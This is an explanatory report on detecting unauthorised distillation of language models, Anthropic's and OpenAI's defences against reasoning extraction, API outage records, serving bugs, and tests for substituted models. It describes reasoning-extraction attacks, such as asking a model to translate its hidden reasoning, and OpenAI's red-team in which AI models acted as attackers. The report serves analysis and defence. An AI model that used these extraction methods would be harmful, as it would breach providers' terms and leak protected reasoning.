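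Lee's simulated distillers resembled benign power users in their number of sessions a day (about four, compared with five) and requests per session (33, compared with 25). They differed most clearly in how regularly they sent requests. The gaps between a distiller's requests varied by about 8 seconds, compared with about 45 for a power user. Distillers also repeated similar wording while covering new subjects quickly.

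Lee trained a detector made of many small decision trees. Its precision, averaged across all levels of recall, was 0.993 when the labels for malicious sessions came from the simulator's true answers, but 0.313 when they were the kind a real safety team would have.

Missing labels can cause most of a drop like this. In the simulation, only 10% of distillation sessions ever received a label. If a perfect detector flagged 100 such sessions and only ten had labels, the other 90 would count as false alarms, and the measured precision would be 10%. Labels for distillation also arrived after a median delay of 90 days, while the active part of a campaign typically lasted about 33 days. A team that waits for confirmed labels would therefore often learn what a campaign looked like after it had ended.

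The detector also had to name the type of abuse. Lee scored this with macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all nine classes, so a rare type of abuse counts as much as benign use. A detector that labels everything benign would be right 98% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.11, because it scores zero on the other eight classes.

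At first, the detector assigned each session to its most probable class and had a macro-F1 of 0.295. This rule favours the benign class because most sessions are benign. A session with a 60% chance of being benign and a 40% chance of being distillation is classified as benign, although 40% is a strong warning sign when only 2% of all sessions are malicious. Lee raised macro-F1 to 0.489 by adding thresholds to the decision rule, without reducing accuracy. The thresholds require almost no extra computation, but the detector still makes many errors.

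These numbers are weak evidence of how well a detector would work on real traffic. Lee chose the simulated distillers' habits by hand, so the 0.993 mostly shows that the detector could learn differences Lee had put into the data. The simulated campaigns averaged about 12 accounts, far fewer than the network of 20,000 that Anthropic described. Lee also left detecting whole campaigns to later work, although the providers say they found the strongest signs at that level.

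### False alarms when 2% of sessions are malicious

Suppose a provider has a million sessions, of which 2% are malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of those. How useful its warnings are depends heavily on how often it flags honest sessions:

| Share of honest sessions flagged | Malicious sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
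| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |

Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of honest sessions, more than a third of its flags would be wrong. That share rises as malicious use becomes rarer. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, which is the low end of Lee's range for single requests, only about 8% of flags would be correct in the best row of the table.

Providers can reduce false accusations by looking at several sessions together. Suppose a provider acts only when at least five of an account's 20 sessions are flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions, each independently, the chance of acting against an honest account is roughly one in 700,000. Real errors aren't independent, though. A researcher who sends regular, repetitive queries through the API may look like a distiller in every session, and checking more sessions would only make the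 provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the detector. An account holder can see a ban and appeal it. NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend that providers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 9,800 honest sessions in a million would get worse answers. The provider would be deliberately making its service less reliable for these customers, who could not tell the altered answers from ordinary model mistakes.

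### Doubts about attribution

Providers can link accounts to each other more easily than they can show who directed them. When a reseller forwards a customer's requests through its own accounts, those accounts may share a payment card and an address, but these identify the reseller. To identify the customer, the provider needs evidence that remains after forwarding, such as details in the requests themselves.

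Anthropic says it had such metadata and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It hasn't published the metadata, so outsiders can't judge how specific it was. A match with a senior employee's profile is better evidence than a shared network address, but it is unclear how many of the 3.4 million exchanges had that match and how many Anthropic added because the accounts looked alike.

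OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and doesn't know whether the rest is related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and refused to share more "for security reasons". Prompts of this kind also don't prove distillation. Panfilov and colleagues were testing the same weakness in early July, so security researchers may account for a few of the suspicious users.

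According to the government advisory, DeepSeek copied from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both US models came out after mid-2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek later released updated models under the V3 name, which might explain part of the mismatch, but the stated period would still be wrong. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights, so anyone can run it without an account. These errors don't show that the main allegation is false, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully.

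Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article doesn't include a reply. Martindale reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. China was responding to possible sanctions, and its warning doesn't establish what the companies did.

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in how people read the evidence. Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports to China, and OpenAI supports both tighter controls and a law that would let the government punish foreign distillers. Both companies also compete with those they accuse. These interests are a good reason to want independent checks, but only the providers have the logs, so nobody else could have discovered the campaigns.

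Even if the attributions are right, the effect on the accused companies' models is uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the core question. The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Billions of tokens is small compared with the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, but teaching an existing model a specific skill takes far less data, so the volume doesn't show whether the effect was large or small.

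### Where ordinary use of answers ends

Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. Developers regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The providers object to others distilling their models without permission, and argue that a copy may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The Decoder notes the irony of Google and OpenAI complaining about data theft.

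OpenAI made its rules more precise in a new usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, customers may not use OpenAI's models or their answers to build a substitute for those models. The ban covers writing training data or tasks, grading or ranking answers, and selecting data. It applies even if the customer does this for someone else and never trains a model. Customers need advance approval to resell direct access to a model, but not to build it into a feature of their own app.

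Some cases are hard to classify. A bank that uses GPT's answers to train a small classifier for customer emails probably isn't building a substitute for GPT, but a start-up that uses them to train a general writing assistant might be. The US agencies' account of MiniMax includes its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to write and analyse internal software. Thousands of companies use Claude Code this way. MiniMax may have broken Anthropic's regional rules by doing so, but writing software with a model is different from training on its answers. People also publish model answers on the web, where another developer may collect them without agreeing to the provider's terms.

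### Anthropic's 90–99% reduction

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence.

Anthropic's first layer of defence checks that the conversation around a block of reasoning hasn't changed. The company applies this check to new API accounts on several models and to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The second layer is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. The third discourages repeated attempts through tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts,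 some within two hours of their first attack.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as counting "reasoning tokens", so the reported reduction doesn't cover ordinary answers, which distillers can still collect. The reduction also applies to Anthropic's own platform, although the campaigns Anthropic described in February also used outside cloud platforms.

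Extraction that Anthropic missed could change the result a lot. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 billion tokens, of which Anthropic could see 80 billion. If the defences cut visible extraction by 99% but did not affect the rest, the total would fall by only 79%.

Anthropic also tested how much less a model learns from summaries of reasoning than from the full reasoning. A model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. It's impossible to say how much of the benefit the summaries preserved without the same model's score before training.

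The classifier can also block honest customers. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would be impressive, but an AI agent may send hundreds of requests for one task. At exactly 0.1%, and if errors are independent, a task of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, and the customer pays for the blocked request. Anthropic loses revenue too. According to 许, it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Claude Opus 5.5's normal prices, each trillion would be worth between $4 million and $20 million, depending on the mix of input and output. The lost revenue gives less scrupulous providers a reason to do nothing, and distillers can move to whichever provider has the weakest defences.

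### OpenAI's fall from 54.0% to 0.2%

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar combination of defences. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and uses classifiers to check the prompt, the answer and any data the model sends to outside tools, which could otherwise reveal its reasoning. GPT-6.2 also discards later reasoning if a client changes an earlier part of the conversation.

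To test these defences, OpenAI had six AI models act as attackers. They could see only what an outside customer sees, and they changed their approach in response to the answers. The average success rates were:

| Reasoning that the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
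| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is more informative than a count of banned accounts, because OpenAI knew how many attacks were made and which ones worked. The higher figure also matters because GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign. Banning the accounts had not made the reasoning hard to extract, since more than half of these attacks on earlier reasoning still worked.

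The drop in success rate from 54.0% to 0.2% matters a lot to a distiller. If each of the 16,000 prompts from late July had been one such attack, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the old rate and 32 at the new one, and 32 pieces of reasoning are almost useless for training. The low rate is less reassuring for a customer whose hidden reasoning contains a password, since one success is enough to leak it.

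The comparison changes both the model and its defences, so it doesn't show which made the difference. OpenAI's attackers may also have missed methods that a patient human would find. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no rate for honest requests blocked by mistake. A filter that refused every request would score 0%, so the success rate means little without that figure.

The change will affect some honest developers. If an application replaces old messages with a summary or trims tool output, GPT-6.2 can lose its later reasoning and have to start again, which costs more, takes longer and may give a worse answer. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without editing it, or using its compression function, which preserves the later reasoning.

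OpenAI also measured how much the hidden reasoning helps in training another model. It trained two copies of one model on programming and defensive security work, one with the full reasoning and the other with summaries. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit known software flaws, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% and the copy trained on summaries scored 26.2% when both could think for a long time. With a much smaller limit on thinking, the full-reasoning copy scored 13.6% and the summary copy 18.0%. Protecting the reasoning therefore seems to slow the transfer of dangerous skills in some conditions, but a distiller can learn a good deal from summaries alone.

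### What outsiders could check

Independent testers could repeat OpenAI's experiment with their own attacks, using only a customer's access. They would need the provider's permission, since its policy now bans attempts to extract reasoning, and a way to confirm that the extracted text is genuine. They could also send many legitimate requests and count how many the provider blocks. They should measure both rates on the same version of the service, because a provider can easily improve one by making the other worse.

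Attribution is harder to check without exposing customers' data. A provider could give an auditor the suspected accounts' records with the companies' names removed, along with records from some groups of honest accounts. If the auditor picked out the same groups as the provider and traced them to the same companies, the accusation would be much stronger. Cloud platforms and payment companies hold separate records that could confirm or contradict the provider's.

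Outsiders can also examine the accused companies' models, several of which have public weights. A provider could include harmless but unusual phrasings in its answers to suspected accounts, leave a sealed list of them with a third party, and later check whether a new model reproduces them. A clear match would be good evidence that the developer trained on those answers, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had collected them itself or bought them from a reseller.

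## Outage records and post-mortems

Providers publish more about their outages than about distillation campaigns, but in both cases they choose what to disclose. An API can fail by returning no response, responding too late to be useful, or returning a degraded response without an error. Public records cover missing responses fairly well, late ones poorly, and degraded ones hardly at all.

### Failures and recoveries up to August 2024

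Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every outage and incident notice that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024. They analysed 537 incident reports on eight services. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs and chatbots, they found:

| Service | Median time to resolve | Mean time to resolve | Median time between incidents | Mean time between incidents |
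|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 2.56 hours | 1.99 days | 5.64 days |
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 3.64 hours | 2.04 days | 4.01 days |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.81 hours | 2.09 days | 5.22 days |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 3.16 hours | 1.74 days | 4.79 days |

The typical incident ended sooner on Anthropic's API than on OpenAI's, and Chu and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's API recovered faster. However, its mean incident duration was higher because a few incidents were very long. Across all of each company's services, 7.7% of Anthropic's incidents lasted more than a day, compared with 6% of OpenAI's.

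These times run from the provider's first notice until it declares the incident resolved, so they don't exactly match how long customers experience disruption. For OpenAI's API, about 60% of the time passed after engineers had deployed a fix, while they were checking it. The first notice can also be late. When ChatGPT failed on 10 April 2024, user complaints rose about 26 minutes before OpenAI began investigating.

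Incidents seem to cluster. If they happened independently at a constant rate, the median gap between them would be about 69% of the mean, or 3.9 days for OpenAI's API. The actual median was 2 days. Months with many incidents also tended to follow one another. Growth could explain part of this, because a service that fails more often as it expands will have most of its short gaps near the end of the period. OpenAI and Anthropic also had more incidents on weekdays, with a peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Customers use the services most at those hours, and engineers probably make most of their changes then, so the records don't show how much each contributes to the pattern.

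### Causes of outages in 2026

Only 6% of the reports that Chu and colleagues studied included a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong. OpenAI has published several post-mortems for 2026.

According to OpenAI (2026), the outage of 23 July began with routine maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The maintenance spread to network devices it wasn't meant to touch and cut routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic elsewhere after 65 minutes, and service recovered. Then the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks dropped traffic in other regions. Service fully recovered 6 hours and 42 minutes after the outage began.

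Two days later, a configuration update turned out to be incompatible with an internal service that logins depended on. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers removed the update within 51 minutes and tried to block it. A bug in the deployment system made the block ineffective, so automation undid the first recovery, as it had in the earlier July outage. It reinstalled the update an hour and a half later, causing another 34 minutes of errors.

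Retries can also prolong a failure, as queueing theory predicts. On 20 April, a brief fault overloaded OpenAI's authentication system, and OpenAI (2026) lists retries among the things that kept it from recovering. The disruption lasted about 100 minutes. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes almost ten hours of elevated errors at Anthropic on 26 and 27 March to a slow internal network.

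None of these faults was in a model, so a customer who tested only the quality of the model's answers would have learned nothing about the risk.

Late answers get less attention. OpenAI reports that in one incident, an internal service kept opening connections to a shared system until requests to OpenAI's main API took longer than normal to start producing text. Some requests from its coding tool, Codex, also received error code 429, which normally means that the client has exceeded its rate limit. A developer who trusted that error code would have looked for the fault in their own program. Whether an answer is too late depends on the client's deadline, so a provider can't produce a single count of late answers that is right for every client.

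### What an uptime percentage leaves out

Providers summarise their reliability as the percentage of time a service was available, usually over the past 90 days. To convert it into hours per year:

hours of downtime = (1 − uptime) × 8,760

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic reported on 4 September 2026. The June figures come from Anthropic (2026).

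| Service | Date | Reported 90-day uptime | Downtime per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | 4 September | 99.94% | 5 hours |
| ChatGPT | 4 September | 99.64% | 32 hours |
| Claude API | 4 September | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Claude API | 10 June | 99.17% | 73 hours |
| claude.ai | 4 September | 99.4% | 53 hours |
| claude.ai | 10 June | 98.82% | 103 hours |

These figures understate how long some customers had problems. Chu and colleagues explain that providers such as OpenAI counted a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. Under that rule, 1,675 minutes of partial outages at Anthropic's API counted as 502. If the same rule still applied in September 2026, the Claude API's 10.8 hours of downtime in 90 days could represent up to 36 hours of partial outage.

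OpenAI's uptime figure for its APIs omits even more. An uptime of 99.94% allows 78 minutes of downtime in 90 days, yet the two July outages in that period disrupted the API for some users for about eight hours in total. The percentage can be correct only if it gives little weight to failures that affect only some requests. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) cautions that availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may differ.

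Reliability looks far worse when measured by open incidents. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) lists 704 hours with at least one open incident from June to August. This total greatly overstates downtime, because an incident can concern one minor feature and stay open while engineers monitor a fix.

User complaints provide a check that the provider doesn't control, but they have faults too. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of Downdetector, a site where people report problems. Across four AI apps, days with more than ten times a service's median number of complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. Reliability probably did get worse, but a service that gains users quickly will also cross a fixed threshold more often. People also blame the wrong service. When ChatGPT,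 Claude and Grok failed on 3 September 2026, Downdetector received about 500 complaints about Gemini, although Google had announced no outage.

The most useful uptime figure for a customer is one it measures itself, by logging every request and counting how many got an answer before the deadline. This method does not detect answers that arrive on time but are worse than they should be.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs

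In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse without causing errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

From 5 August, the routing bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the most text a model can take in at once). It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The problem was much rarer on other companies' cloud platforms,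 peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's.

The corruption bug came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

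The compiler bug had a longer history. The compiler translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, and those instructions used 16-bit numbers for some calculations and 32-bit numbers for others, so two steps could identify different tokens as most likely. For example, one step might calculate the highest probability as 0.4012, and another might keep only tokens that reach this value. If the second step has stored the same token's probability less precisely, as 0.4004, it discards the most likely token.

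Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. Engineers struggled to reproduce the fault because it could appear or vanish depending on which calculations ran nearby or whether debugging tools were on. They switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

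Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the corruption and compiler bugs affected. It also doesn't measure how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the 16% is the share of requests at risk, not the share that got bad answers.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and released them to a small group first, but the tests were too noisy to detect the faults reliably. If a model normally gets 80% right on a 500-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of those answers were wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points. Claude also often recovered from a single bad token, so a damaged answer could still pass.

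The benchmarks couldn't catch a routing error unless they ran through the same routing as customers' requests. Privacy rules reasonably limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about, but this slowed the search for the bugs. Because three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

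The public record was also slow. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status notice for these bugs, marks them as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing bug began. The bugs probably never showed up in uptime figures, because the requests succeeded.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Bad answers are much harder to detect because a healthy server often gives different answers to the same request, even when the client sets the temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) to zero. *Notes & Learnings* (2025) summarises the best-known explanation for this variation, which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in September 2025.

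Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

He's team found that the order of additions varies mainly with the size of the batch. The most efficient way to divide up a long sum depends on that size, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parts of the GPU finished at unpredictable times, but this was rarely the cause. In most of a model's calculations, the GPU uses the same order every time it processes the same batch. Changing the order makes only a tiny difference to the result,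 but as in GRIEF's tests, that difference can change the rest of an answer.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that one prompt run 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. When the researchers used code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Morph, which sells a code-editing service, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. That is a lot for a provider short of GPUs, though it may be acceptable on a test server.

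Different answers are usually about equally good, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a fault such as the corruption that GRIEF found. Tests have to compare many answers to detect a shift in quality or style.

### Tests for substituted models

A provider could also degrade answers on purpose by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem facing an outside auditor, who sees only the API's answers and perhaps some token probabilities. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned version or an unrelated model. A good test should detect the substitution without flagging honest providers.

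*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API's answers with those from a genuine copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor scores the API's answer and a set of genuine answers, then finds where the API's answer ranks among them. Each rank is equally likely if the API serves the same model in the same way, so answers that keep landing near the top or bottom indicate a difference in the model or how it is served. The researchers tested the method on compressed, fine-tuned and completely replaced models.

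A dishonest provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising common benchmark questions and answering those properly. Differences in settings between honest providers can also look like substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for these differences by checking how unusual each answer would be from the advertised model at a range of temperatures. If an honest provider uses an unexpected temperature, its answers still look normal at some temperature in the range, whereas a different model produces some answers that look unusual at every temperature.

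The researchers collected 143,955 responses from real APIs, including 26 honest endpoints for two open models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at every honest endpoint. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit took 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents, plus a few minutes of GPU time.

This is an impressive result for a test that needs only text, but a customer who ran it weekly could get three or four false alarms a year with an honest provider. Repeating the test would help if chance caused the alarm, but not much if the cause was an unusual but honest setup.

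Both tests also need a local copy of the advertised model, so they are suited to checking companies that sell access to open models. Many of these companies compete on price and have a motive to cut costs. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can use the tests on Claude or GPT. Anthropic states in its post-mortem that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers mostly can't verify this.

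### Pinned versions and repeated test prompts

Many APIs let a client pin a model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of the latest. Pinning protects an application from planned model changes. It would not have protected customers who pinned Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's bugs, because those bugs changed how the servers routed requests and chose tokens, not the models themselves.

Sending enough test prompts from a fixed set around the clock can catch such faults. If a fault hits a share f of requests at random, it takes roughly 3/f requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 375 requests for the routing bug at 0.8%, and fewer than 20 at 16%. Each request should start a new conversation, because follow-up messages tended to stay on one server.

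A customer can see faulty output without recognising the fault. A simple program can detect Thai characters in an English answer, but not a slightly worse argument. To detect subtle faults, the customer has to compare pass rates before and after a change. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88% requires about 3,800 answers from each period. At 500 tokens per answer and Claude Opus 5.5's normal price, 3,800 answers cost about $38, plus the cost of the prompts. Most businesses could afford to run this test weekly, but few would want to pay for it every hour.

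The test prompts should resemble the application's traffic in length, language and use of tools, and go to the same endpoint in the same region. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on production servers. This is probably the most valuable change it announced, because the provider can test every group of servers, while a customer can test only those that handle its requests.

### Falling back to another provider

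When an API fails, an application can switch to a competitor's model, which is more reliable than switching to another model from the same company. On 23 November 2026, a single incident raised error rates on all of Anthropic's main models. It lasted 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). In older data from Chu and colleagues, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the Anthropic services they studied, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of the OpenAI services.

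Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different companies' outages and suggest using one company's service as a backup for another's. Their counts support this for the APIs, which had outages on the same day only once. The chatbots' outages look less independent, since ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, compared with about 3 expected from its overall rate. The numbers are small and both services fail more on weekdays, so the difference may be due to chance or to this shared weekday pattern.

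Later events give more reason for doubt. If failures were independent, the September uptime figures imply that ChatGPT and claude.ai would be down together for:

0.0036 × 0.006 × 8,760 hours ≈ 11 minutes per year

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. Anthropic may have been one of them, since *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it rents that data centre from SpaceX. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. OpenAI's notice for that day listed parts of ChatGPT and Codex but not its API, so an application that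 switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's might have kept working.

Customers can't easily find out which data centres and networks two providers share. During an outage, they may also all switch providers at once. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) points out that providers wait months for new GPUs and can't add capacity in minutes, so a large outage at one company could also slow its competitors.

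A backup model may also misread a prompt that engineers tuned for the main model, call tools in another format, or refuse different requests. The backup's provider receives the application's data, perhaps under weaker retention terms, and the gateway that switches between providers has to hold keys for both. An operator can find many of these problems in advance by sending a small share of ordinary traffic to the backup every day and running the same test prompts on it as on the main model.

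Fallback responds to errors and timeouts, so it would not have helped with Anthropic's bugs unless something else had flagged the bad answers. If an application quietly switches to a weaker model, its users get worse answers with no error, which is the problem substitution tests are meant to detect. The application should tell users about the switch and record which model produced each answer.
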